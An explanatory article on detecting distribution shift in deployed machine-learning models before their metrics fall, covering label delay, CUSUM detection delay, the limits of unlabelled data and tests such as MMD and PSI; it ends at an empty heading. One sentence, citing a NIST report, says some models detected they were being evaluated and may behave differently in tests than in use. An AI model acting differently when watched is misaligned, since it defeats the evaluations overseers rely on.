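# How to detect that a deployed model's environment has changed before its performance metrics do

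## Why do a model's metrics move only after its environment has changed?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns a relation from past data and applies it to new cases. It is deployed once people rely on it for real work. A typical example is a bank's fraud model, which takes the details of a card payment, such as the amount, the shop and the time of day, and estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. Some weeks later the bank learns whether it was, usually from whether the cardholder disputed the charge. That answer is called the label. A metric is a score that compares many of a model's outputs with their labels, such as the error rate or the share of frauds the model catches.

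A model's environment is everything outside it that determines its inputs and the right answers. For a card-fraud model, that includes cardholders, shops, fraudsters and the firms that supply the data. When the environment changes, the model keeps applying what it learned from the old one. A regime change is a lasting change that makes the relationships the model learned unreliable. Early detection means noticing a regime change before the metrics get worse. This matters because the metrics nearly always move late, and some never move.

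### What can change

Statisticians write P(X) for the distribution of inputs, P(Y) for how common each outcome is, and P(Y|X) for the probability of an outcome given an input.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The pixels differ, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not change.

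Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, P(Y), while the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of flu, which more patients have in winter than in summer, though its symptoms are the same.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a shop's recommendation system that works well all winter but still offers Santa hats long after Christmas, when a shopper with the same browsing history should get different recommendations.

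Definitions of "concept drift" vary. *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* (Werner, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, which would cover all of the examples above. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) calls a change in P(Y|X) "real" drift and a change in P(X) "virtual" drift. Below, "concept drift" means a change in P(Y|X).

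The categories overlap. A patient with a fever is more likely to have flu during a flu epidemic than in July, so a label shift usually changes P(Y|X) as well. As a rule of thumb, *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests assuming covariate shift where the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift where the outcome causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms.

Changes also differ in their timing. Hinder and colleagues distinguish an abrupt switch, a smooth shift, a period in which old and new cases arrive mixed together, and a recurring pattern, such as a seasonal one. The Santa hats are an example of the last kind. A monitor that compares January with December will correctly raise an alarm every year, even though the change is seasonal and not a regime change.

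### Where the delay comes from

Before release, engineers set aside part of their data and score the model on it. This score, called a held-out metric, depends on the model and the test set. If neither changes, the score stays the same, apart from random variation in models whose outputs vary from run to run. Repeating the test can reveal a change to the model but not a change in the environment, because every test case comes from the old environment.

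A held-out set can even miss a difference between the training data and deployment that exists on the first day. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a video-game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because it had learned to recognize the single texture that the engine used for every roadside.

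Time has a similar effect when the source stays the same. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compares the scores of three models that predict clicks on online advertisements on randomly chosen held-out cases with their scores on the nearest future days. AUC, the chance that a model ranks a clicked advertisement above an unclicked one, was 0.0135 to 0.0141 higher on the random cases. The simplest model's calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and the actual click rates, was 0.0051 on the random cases and 0.0092 on the future days. Part of the AUC gap may come from the larger training set in the random comparison, and the gap nearly disappeared at a second cut-off date. The simplest model's calibration error was still about twice as large on future cases as on random ones.

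Live metrics reflect the current environment because they score recent cases from actual use, but they can't be computed until those cases are labeled. In online retail, a common fraud label is the chargeback, a refund that the card's issuing bank initiates. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018), a case study on Microsoft's e-commerce data, attributes the delay to the time cardholders need to notice the misuse of their card and then file a dispute. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the interval between a decision and its label the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions. Payment firms often evaluate fraud models over windows of 120 days or more. Regulated firms then need more time to validate and install a corrected model, so the whole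 interval can exceed six months.

Some labels never arrive. A lender learns whether accepted applicants repay, but never whether rejected applicants would have. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) points out that the model's own decisions therefore determine which cases its operator can use to check it. If the economy changed and many rejected applicants became good risks, the lender's live error rate would not change.

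Labels can also go unused after they arrive. Dolin and colleagues describe the usual checks on clinical models as manual and sporadic, and cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

Averaging over time also adds a delay. If the error rate suddenly rises, a 30-day average shows only a third of the rise ten days after the first affected labels arrive. A shorter window reacts faster but may contain no examples of a rare outcome such as fraud, in which case the share of frauds caught is zero divided by zero. Prati and de Faria note that software often reports this undefined value as 0 or 1, which makes the metric jump on the dashboard without any real change.

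Averaging over people also hides declines within groups. If a model's error rate is 8% for everyone and then jumps to 40% for a group that makes up 5% of cases, the overall rate rises only to 9.6%. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) write in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* that performance loss "is rarely uniform". Scoring each group separately helps if the operator has recorded the right groups. For chest X-rays and skin lesions, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) reports larger performance gaps between groups that an algorithm found in the images' learned features than between groups defined by recorded facts such as the patient's sex.

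Even a prompt and detailed metric measures the model's errors, which reflect the environment only indirectly. Suppose a fraud model catches 60% of frauds and clears 99% of honest payments. If frauds rise from 2% to 10% of payments, its error rate rises from 1.8% to 4.9%, although it handles each kind of payment as well as before. A change that improves accuracy is easier to overlook. If a model predicts repayment for every member of a group, and the share who repay rises from 60% to 90%, P(Y|X) has changed a great deal but the model's accuracy has improved. Hinder and colleagues call the link between real drift and a model's loss, its numerical measure of error, "rather vague", and advise against using the loss as a general monitor of change.

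Safety tests have the weaknesses of any held-out set, and they also cover only the failures that somebody thought of in advance. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, observe that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the dynamics of real use. One participant in the institute's workshops, which brought in about 200 outside experts, said that it "changes the stakes" whether the users are children, doctors or people in elder care. If developers test a chatbot on office workers' requests, its safety score can stay perfect while schoolchildren start using it, because the test contains nothing that a child would ask. Rao and colleagues also report that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave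 differently in a test than in use.

### Leading indicators

If the metric is late, an operator can look for a leading indicator, a measurement that tends to move before the metric does. Epidemiologists have studied leading indicators closely because confirmed cases and hospital admissions reach them late, much as labels reach a bank late. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* (Mellor, Tang and colleagues, 2026), written by analysts at the UK Health Security Agency, distinguishes three claims that people make when they say that one series leads another.

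An association lead means that the two series line up in hindsight when the analyst shifts one of them in time. This kind of lead is the easiest to find and the weakest. A predictive lead means that the indicator improves forecasts of the metric on data not used to fit the forecasting model. A fair test compares these forecasts with ones based only on the metric's own past, which are often already good. In one study that Mellor and colleagues cite, adding COVID-19 case counts did not consistently improve forecasts of hospital admissions.

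An operational lead is the part of a predictive lead that remains after accounting for data collection time, reporting delays and later revisions. If an indicator moves two weeks before the metric but takes a week to reach the analyst, the operational lead is one week. Revisions can shorten it further, because a retrospective study usually uses corrected figures that nobody had at the time.

An indicator that reaches the operator of a deployed model late can often still give warning, because the metric is late too. Mellor and colleagues describe a study in which the COVID-19 virus in wastewater led positive tests by more when the researchers dated the tests by publication than when they dated them by sampling. Waiting for labels delays a model's metrics in the same way. If labels take 30 days, an indicator that moves on the same day as the error rate and reaches the operator a day later gives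 29 days' warning. An indicator can therefore shorten the time that harm goes unnoticed even if it doesn't precede the harm.

Some leading indicators are useless however early they move. New hospital admissions rise before the number of occupied beds does, but Mellor and colleagues explain that planners learn little from this because the bed count is built from past admissions and lengths of stay, so the two series are versions of one measurement. A model's daily error rate leads its 30-day average for the same reason. A credible indicator needs a mechanism that explains its timing, and stating one is among the ten recommendations that Mellor and colleagues make. For example, people may search the web for their symptoms a few days after infection and enter hospital some days later, in which case searches should lead admissions by about the time between the two.

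### How long detection takes

Even a prompt indicator fluctuates from day to day, so somebody has to decide when a movement is large enough to act on. Statisticians have studied this problem mathematically for most of a century, under the name sequential change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the standard version, in which observations arrive one at a time, from a distribution f₀ until some unknown moment and from a different distribution f₁ afterwards. The aim is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after that moment while limiting the rate of false alarms.

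An early method, the Shewhart chart, compares the latest observation with a fixed limit. It ignores everything before, so a small, lasting change can escape it for a long time. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which *Beyond boundaries* (2024) traces to a 1954 paper by Page, accumulates the evidence. Each new observation x receives a score, the logarithm of how much more probable it is under f₁ than under f₀:

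ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

The procedure keeps a running total that starts at zero and can never fall below it:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ))

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold b. Suppose f₀ is an error rate of 8% and f₁ an error rate of 11%. Each error then adds ln(0.11/0.08), or 0.318, to W, and each correct answer subtracts 0.033. While the true rate is 8%, W loses about 0.005 per case on average and stays near zero. At 11%, it gains about 0.0055 per case and climbs. Without the floor at zero, a long period with few errors would push W far below zero, and later errors would have to make up that deficit before W could approach b.

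A lower threshold b detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated series whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th observation, against random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The rise is invisible to the eye, but with a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected it 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, the alarm would have sounded at observation 112, long before the rise.

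How long must one wait at best? The answer depends on two quantities. One is γ, the mean number of observations between false alarms. The other is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old, D(f₁‖f₀), which is the average score ℓ(x) after the change and so measures how much evidence each observation supplies. For yes-or-no observations whose rate goes from p to q,

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

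and the delay, counted in observations, is approximately

ln(γ) / D

*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) gives this ratio as the delay of a CUSUM with its threshold at ln γ, which guarantees an average of at least γ observations between false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) restates the statistician Gary Lorden's result that, as γ grows, the lowest achievable worst-case average delay approaches the same ratio.

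In an invented example, a model's error rate rises overnight from 8% to 11%. The operator receives 200 labels a day, each 30 days after the prediction, and will tolerate one false alarm a year. Then γ is 200 × 365 = 73,000, its logarithm is 11.2, and D is 0.0055. Detection takes about 2,030 labels, or 10 days' worth. The first of those labels arrives 30 days after the change, so the alarm comes on about the fortieth day. The table compares this case with some variants, each with one false alarm a year.

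| What the operator watches (invented figures) | Change | D | Observations needed | Days to gather them | Label delay, days | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, all cases | 8% to 11% | 0.0055 | 2,030 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Error rate, all cases | 8% to 9% | 0.00066 | 17,100 | 85 | 30 | 115 |
| Error rate, all cases, when one group in twenty fails | 8% to 9.6% | 0.0016 | 6,800 | 34 | 30 | 64 |
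| Error rate in that group alone, 10 labels a day | 8% to 40% | 0.39 | 21 | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| One user group's share of 200 sampled requests a day | 5% to 15% | 0.070 | 160 | under 1 | none | under 1 |

Accepting one false alarm a month instead of one a year speeds up detection by only about two days in the first row, because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ. The size of the change matters far more. A rise one third as large takes more than eight times as many labels to detect, since D shrinks roughly with the square of the change.

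The rows on the failing group show that detecting the failure takes 34 days' worth of labels with the overall rate but only two days' worth with the group's own rate. To detect it that early, the operator has to be watching that group. If the operator watched twenty groups of the same size and allowed one false alarm a year across all of them, the requirement would rise from 21 labels to 29, which is still only three days' worth.

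These figures are rough. The guarantee behind a threshold of ln γ is loose, so an operator can use simulation to set a lower threshold, which would cut the ten days in the first row to about five. But the formula is too optimistic in assuming that the operator knows the new error rate in advance and that cases are independent, since real errors cluster and vary with the day of the week. No improvement to the detector can shorten the 30 days of label delay, which make up most of the total in the first row.

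The last row avoids that delay because it needs no labels. A user group that grows from 5% to 15% of requests becomes detectable in about 160 requests, less than a day's sample. Detecting this growth doesn't show that it is harmful. Dolin and colleagues use one statistical test for any change in the data and another for harmful change, meaning that performance has fallen by more than a tolerance the operator chose beforehand.

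The group's growth alone would raise the error rate from 8% to 11% if the model erred on 36.5% of the group's requests and 6.5% of everyone else's. If the model erred equally often on both, the same growth would leave the error rate at 8%. The alarm is the same in both cases, and an operator generally can't tell them apart from the inputs alone, but older labels can help. The group was already supplying ten labels a day when it made up a twentieth of the traffic, so an operator who had tracked its error rate separately could forecast the change in the overall error rate on the first day. That forecast holds as long as the group's new members resemble its earlier ones.

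## What can unlabelled data show about a change, and what can it never show?

Operators who want early warning start with the model's inputs and what it computes from them, such as its predictions and its confidence in each, because these are available before labels arrive. These unlabelled data alone can't show whether the model has become less accurate, and some harmful changes don't alter them at all.

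### Two environments with the same inputs

Suppose a fifth of a lender's applicants work in one industry, and the lender's model predicts they will all repay. At first 90% of them do. Then the industry loses its main export market, and its firms will lay off many workers within a year. New applicants from the industry report the same jobs, salaries and savings as before, but only 40% of them will repay. If the model is still right about 95% of other applicants, its overall accuracy falls from 94% to 84%.

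Now take any number T that the lender can compute from the applications. It could be the average salary, the correlation between age and savings, the model's average confidence, or the rate at which two models disagree. The probability that T exceeds an alarm threshold c depends only on the formula for T and on the distribution of the applications. Neither has changed, so

P(T > c after the change) = P(T > c before the change)

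The left side is the chance of detecting the change, and the right side is the false-alarm rate. A detector that raises a false alarm in 5% of tests will detect this change in 5% of tests. A lower threshold raises both rates equally, and ten million more applications make no difference. The divergence D is zero, so the delay formula ln(γ)/D gives an infinite delay, although the detector will eventually raise an alarm by chance.

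The model's confidence doesn't change either, because the model computes it from the application. If its confidence for these applicants was 90% before the change, it is still 90% afterwards.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Without labels from the new environment, even perfect knowledge of the old one may not be enough to determine a model's new accuracy. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that, without assumptions about the model, the old joint distribution of inputs and outcomes and the exact distribution of the new inputs determine the new accuracy only if they also determine the new P(Y|X).

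Anyone who knows P(Y|X) can calculate the accuracy of any model, which proves one half of the claim. For the other half, suppose two versions of P(Y|X) fit everything the operator knows. Then some model is more accurate under one version than under the other, and the operator can't tell which version is true. Knowing P(Y|X) also gives the operator the best possible predictor, which picks the most probable outcome for each input. Estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary model without labels is therefore as hard as finding that predictor.

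Without new labels, the operator can still reuse old labeled cases by making an assumption about the change. Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) stays the same, so the operator can give more weight to old cases whose kinds of input have become more common. This works only if the old data include every kind of input that now occurs. Under label shift, the operator can instead reweight the old cases by outcome. The two assumptions can give different answers from the same data.

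Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients have flu. A fever occurs in 90% of patients with flu and 10% of those without it, so a model that diagnoses flu in everyone with a fever is wrong about 10% of patients. One month, the share of patients with a fever rises from 26% to 50%. If a flu epidemic is the cause, half of the patients now have flu and the error rate is still 10%. If a neighboring clinic has started sending over its feverish patients, 69% of patients with a fever have flu, as before, and the error rate rises to 16.7%. The model's inputs are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether its error rate has risen. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that no single method can correctly estimate accuracy from unlabelled data under every kind of change.

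They also offer a practical method, average thresholded confidence. The operator uses labeled cases from the old environment to find the confidence level below which the share of predictions equals the error rate. If the model errs on 8% of these cases, and 8% of its predictions have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 15% of new predictions fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 15%. The method assumes that the share of predictions below the threshold still matches the share of errors, although some of those low-confidence predictions can be correct.

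That assumption often holds approximately for images. On new versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, one variant of the method estimated accuracy with an average error of 0.8 percentage points. When the new images showed subtypes of a familiar class that were absent from training, the average error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points, depending on the dataset. For the lender, the method would miss the change completely. The model's confidence scores for applicants have not moved, so the method would estimate 94% accuracy both before and after.

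### When the inputs move a little

Few real changes leave the inputs exactly as they were. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, gives a bound on how much a small movement can help. The bound uses the total variation distance δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An alarm is an event, so its probability can differ by at most δ between the old and new inputs:

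detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ δ

If δ is 0.1 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a detector that uses only the inputs can detect the change at most 15% of the time. Sanderink states the bound as a limit of (1 + δ)/2 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of unchanged periods without an alarm.

Here δ compares whole batches of inputs, so it usually grows with the size of the batch. A shift too small to notice in a hundred cases may be obvious in a million. But if δ is zero for batches of every size, more data can't help detect the shift. Sanderink notes that drift researchers already knew of this zero case, and applies it to models that rank stocks.

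Correlation between cases makes stocks a hard setting. If N scores each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another, their mean has variance

σ² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

With ρ = 0.2, the average over 100 stocks is about as noisy as the average over five independent ones. Adding more stocks barely reduces the noise.

Sanderink tested the idea on a model that ranks up to 100 US stocks linked to AI by their expected return over the next 20 trading days. A second model used the inputs to predict how wrong each stock's ranking would be. Its predictions had a modest correlation of 0.19 with the actual errors. But their daily average across all stocks hardly distinguished bad days, when the ranking ran opposite to the actual returns, from other days. The AUC, which is the chance that a bad day gets a higher warning score than a day that isn't bad, was 0.55, compared with 0.5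 for guessing. A version of average thresholded confidence adapted to stocks had an AUC of 0.47. In the last 84 days of the data, the daily average had an AUC of 0.75, which Sanderink attributes to inputs that were changing at the same time.

A second experiment used 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test set. When Sanderink corrupted the images, for example with blur or noise, eight methods that use no labels all distinguished low-accuracy batches from the rest, with AUCs of at least 0.98. Sanderink then left the images unchanged and shuffled their labels in 95 different ways. The model's loss varied from 0.46 to 16.26, but all eight methods had AUCs of exactly 0.500, no better than chance. As Sanderink acknowledges, the design guarantees this result, because the methods received the same images every time. The experiment illustrates the limit of unlabelled data but does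 not measure how often real changes come close to it.

### Does concept drift usually change the inputs too?

Many operators monitor inputs in the hope that real changes rarely change the labels alone. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) describes their reasoning that events which change how outcomes arise often change the inputs too, so input drift can serve as a proxy for concept drift while labels are missing.

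This is plausible when one cause affects both and the model's inputs record its early effects. In a recession, applicants' incomes may fall and their debts may rise before more of them default. Even then, as with the growing user group earlier, an alarm doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate. Leest and colleagues describe a web shop whose model predicts which customers will leave, based on their age and recent page visits. An advertising campaign brings in younger customers, which shifts the ages but leaves the model as accurate as before. A rival's campaign then draws young customers away, which shifts the page visits and makes the model less accurate. An input drift monitor raises an alarm both times.

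The defense fails when the cause affects something the inputs don't record, or acts only after the model has made its prediction. Three kinds of change often work this way.

- **New fraud tactics.** Fraudsters gain by making their payments look like honest ones. If they learn which amounts and shops the model clears, they can move into that range. Fraud is rare, so the overall distribution of payments hardly changes.
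- **Changed definitions.** A bank may start to count payments that customers were tricked into making as fraud. The payments are the same as before, but some of the correct answers are different.
- **Changed treatment.** Suppose a model predicts deaths from patients' records at admission, and the hospital then adopts a better drug. The records look the same, but fewer patients die. The model now overestimates the risk, although the change is good for patients.

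In Sanderink's stock data, input drift was at best a weak warning that the model would perform poorly. Before 23 of the 39 breakdowns of the ranking (59%), a measure of input drift had not been above its long-run average over the preceding 20 trading days. It had been above average before the other 16, but about half of all periods would meet that condition even if drift were unrelated to breakdowns. The same measure had some value in predicting, ten days ahead, when a slow average of the model's performance would be low (AUC 0.64).

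Broader figures are hard to obtain. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) points out that researchers can rarely verify when drift occurred in real data, so they rely heavily on artificial changes. If a model improves when it is retrained after an alarm, that doesn't prove the alarm was right, because retraining on recent data often helps even when nothing has changed. An operator with old labels can at least check how many past drops in accuracy followed an input alarm. That record is weaker evidence about fraud than about seasons or recessions, because fraudsters change their methods.

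### Why errors are not a reliable sign of drift either

Labels reveal harm directly, but the advice against using a model's loss as a general monitor of change has a mathematical basis. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) shows that monitoring loss can both produce false alarms and miss real changes.

Loss can stay flat while the relation the model learned between inputs and outcomes changes. Suppose a model predicts that everyone in two equally large groups will repay a loan, and 70% of each group do, so the model is wrong 30% of the time. Later, everyone in the first group repays but only 40% of the second group do. The error rate is still 30%, but a model that predicted default for the second group would now be wrong only 20% of the time.

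Loss can also rise when the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), has not changed. Suppose an outcome is positive whenever two measurements have the same sign. If the first measurement is negative in every training case, a model that can only draw a straight boundary learns to predict a positive outcome whenever the second is negative. If the first measurement is positive in every later case, the model is wrong every time, although P(Y|X) is the same. Hinder and colleagues found a milder effect when they tested eight types of model on eleven datasets. Changing only the inputs significantly reduced accuracy for nearly every combination of model and dataset.

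Retraining may not help when loss rises, either. If the share of borrowers who repay falls from 90% to 70% in every group, the error rate triples, but predicting repayment is still the best choice. Hinder and colleagues prove that a rise in loss is a sound signal for retraining if the best achievable loss stays constant and the training method finds the best model given enough data. If loss stays flat even though a better model exists, the problem must have become easier, as it did for the two groups of borrowers. If loss rises and no better model exists, the problem must have become harder.

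### What can break the tie

A few labels can reveal a fall in accuracy that millions of unlabeled cases can't. Suppose the lender learned the outcomes of ten applicants from the affected industry and raised an alarm if the model was right about six or fewer. The false-alarm rate would be 1.3%, and it would catch the fall in accuracy from 90% to 40% about 95% of the time. A random sample of fifty applicants would contain about ten from that industry.

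Early labels can be hard or impossible to get. A radiologist can review a scan today, and a bank can phone a cardholder about a suspicious payment, but nobody can check today whether a new loan will be repaid next year. Experts who provide early labels can also make the same mistakes as the model, for example if a fraud analyst doesn't recognize a new tactic.

When a model predicts an outcome over a long period, part of that outcome may be observable before the period ends. Sanderink's model predicts returns over 20 trading days, but after five days an analyst can compare its ranking with the returns so far. Sanderink smoothed these daily comparisons and passed them to a CUSUM. This monitor detected breakdowns with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.71 for one that waited for the full outcomes.

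The 21 breakdowns in the development data without elevated input drift beforehand are the more relevant test for a silent change. At the same false-alarm rate, the partial-outcome monitor detected ten of them and the slow monitor five. When both detected a breakdown, the partial-outcome monitor did so a median of 25 trading days earlier. That lead is based on at most five events in a historical simulation of one list of stocks, and the partial-outcome monitor still missed more than half of the breakdowns. It also beat an input-drift monitor by a wide margin, but that comparison is partly circular because Sanderink had selected these breakdowns for their lack of input drift.

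The first five days' return is part of the 20-day return, so this method measures part of the metric early instead of predicting it from something else. It works only if the change affects the early part of the outcome. A lender that watches for missed first payments would notice borrowers who are already in trouble, but not those who will lose their jobs a year later.

Knowledge of causes can help before any outcome arrives. Leest and colleagues propose that experts describe in advance the events that could disrupt a model, how each would change the inputs, and whether it would make the model wrong. When the inputs drift, software compares these scenarios using Bayes' rule:

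new odds = old odds × (probability of the inputs under scenario A / probability of the inputs under scenario B)

For the web shop, a shift in customers' ages points to its own advertising, and a shift in young customers' page visits points to the rival. Leest and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated scenarios, where it was more accurate when the experts' estimates were more precise. If two scenarios predict the same inputs, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The lender therefore can't tell from its applications whether the industry is in trouble, but news of the lost export market can change the old odds directly. A monitor that follows the separate processes producing inputs and outcomes uses causal knowledge more systematically.

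Reports from people can also reveal a change that the model's inputs don't show. The equality between detection and false-alarm rates applies only to detectors that use those inputs alone. Borrowers who call to ask about delaying payments, or loan officers who hear of planned layoffs, provide information that isn't on the application forms. If such reports become more frequent after the change, a detector that counts them can do better than chance even though the applications look the same as before.

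## How do drift detectors work, and how early have they fired?

A drift detector is a statistical procedure that raises an alarm when recent data differ from reference data by more than chance would explain. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that most detectors share. The detector keeps a window of reference data and a window of recent data, measures the distance between them, and applies a rule to decide whether that distance is large enough to report. Detectors differ mainly in whether they compare the inputs, the model's outputs, the predictions of several models, or estimates of the model's errors.

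A fixed reference window, such as the training data, lets slow changes add up until they become visible, but harmless changes add up too. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, monitored a credit model against a fixed reference on 1.37 million loans spanning eleven years. In the later years, ordinary drift alone pushed the combined alarm score to its ceiling. A sliding reference window, which follows just behind the recent one, avoids this problem but can miss a slow change because both windows move with it. Larger windows are less noisy but take longer to fill. Lukats and colleagues found that none of the publications they reviewed explained how to choose window size.

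### Comparing two samples

For a single variable, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Its statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

where F(x) is the share of cases with a value of at most x. If 40% of old payments and 47% of new ones are for $20 or less, D is at least 0.07.

Images and patient records contain many variables, and a change may affect only how they combine. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, converts each case x into a long list of numbers φ(x), averages the lists within each window, and measures the distance between the two averages:

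MMD² = ‖ average of φ(x) over the reference window − average of φ(y) over the recent window ‖²

The conversion is needed because plain averages miss many changes. Suppose a measurement is always 0 in the old data, but in the new data is −1 half the time and +1 the other half. Its average is 0 in both. If one entry of φ is the cosine of the measurement, the average of that entry falls from 1 to 0.54. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026), a study of chest X-ray classifiers, uses 256 such cosines with random frequencies.

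How large an MMD counts as a change depends on the data, so the detector estimates this by shuffling. Badea and colleagues compare windows of 200 cases each. Their procedure pools the 400 cases, splits them at random into two groups of 200, and recomputes the MMD, 999 times in all. If b of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + 999)

If nothing has changed, the real split is one more random split, so the test gives a p-value of 0.05 or less about 5% of the time.

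The slowest monitor that Badea and colleagues timed took about 6 milliseconds of calculation per window, so nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for the window to fill. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to two others, where accuracy was about 5 to 14 percentage points lower. Detection rates generally rose as the window grew from 16 to 32 to 64 photographs, although one test did well even with 16.

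Very large windows have the opposite problem, because the test then detects differences too small to matter. In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) monitored three models that forecast a product's average daily sales at a given location over the next seven days. They could measure a forecast's accuracy only a week later, so they wanted a number available on the day of the forecast that would predict a fall in accuracy. They hypothesized that a test for drift in the inputs or the forecasts would provide it.

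None of the reported Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests found an operationally meaningful change, though all were highly significant. With 332,000 rows in each window, a test statistic (D) of only 0.0033 is significant at the 5% level. On March 20, 2022, one model's forecasts had a D of 0.065, about twenty times that threshold. The share of forecasts below any given value therefore differed from the share in the training data by at most 6.5 percentage points. The model's errors stayed stable throughout the month.

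Eck and colleagues also computed the Bhattacharyya coefficient, the integral of √(p(x)q(x)) over all x, which is 1 when two distributions p and q are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. It measures the size of a difference, so more data alone doesn't make it indicate a larger change, and it varied far less than D from day to day. They didn't specify what value should trigger an alarm. They acknowledge that their data could not show whether drift precedes a decline in performance, because none of the three models got worse.

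### Monitoring outputs and uncertainty

A detector can apply the same tests to the model's outputs, which are fewer than the inputs and closer to the decisions. In finance, a common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The operator sorts the model's scores into bins and compares the share p of old cases in each bin with the share q of new cases:

PSI = sum over bins of (q − p) × ln(q/p)

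Suppose a fraud model gives a high score to 10% of payments and a low score to the rest. If the share of high scores rises to 20%, the PSI is 0.08. If it rises to 30%, the PSI is 0.27. Solozobov reports that the industry commonly treats a PSI above 0.2 as drift. Like the Bhattacharyya coefficient, the PSI measures the size of a difference. The 0.2 threshold is a convention and doesn't correspond to any particular loss of accuracy.

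Other detectors track the model's uncertainty, for example its average confidence or the entropy of its predictions, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. These detectors rely on the assumption that a model tends to be less sure about unfamiliar cases, but a model can be confident and wrong. When Solozobov changed only P(Y|X) in the loan data, none of the four monitors (of scores, inputs, entropy and confidence) moved at all, as the equality in the previous section implies.

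A detector can also use the model's uncertainty to judge a single case, without waiting to fill a window. Almansour and Tonguz tested six methods that score one photograph at a time, some of them based on the model's confidence. When they set the thresholds to catch 95% of photographs from a new collection, the methods also flagged 83% to 88% of the familiar ones. An operator who needs a reliable alarm therefore usually has to wait and combine many cases.

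### COVID-19 as a natural experiment

Few studies have tested drift detectors on a real change with a known date. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived in March 2020. The classifier detected 14 diseases and other abnormalities. The main detector applied MMD to compressed images combined with the classifier's outputs.

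The classifier's AUC, averaged over the 14 conditions, hardly changed during the first wave. The detector responded to both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but with a delay. It therefore detected a change that did not show in the average AUC, but it gave no early warning of a fall in that average because there was no clear fall.

Average performance can stay flat even if some patients are worse off. Kore and colleagues point out that a classifier may label a new disease as normal, and that the drift affecting the inputs can also distort automatically generated labels. They also created artificial shifts by changing the mix of patients. When they changed the share of patients from particular hospital sites, the averaged metrics moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual diseases were more sensitive.

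The artificial shifts also show how many images the method needs. When Kore and colleagues raised the proportion of male patients by various amounts, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images in each sample, but with 4,000 it fell below 0.05 once the increase reached 40%. At 100 X-rays a day, 4,000 images would take 40 days to collect. Sensitivity also varied by group, for reasons they could not explain. The method detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65.

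### Alarms on changes that cannot alter a prediction

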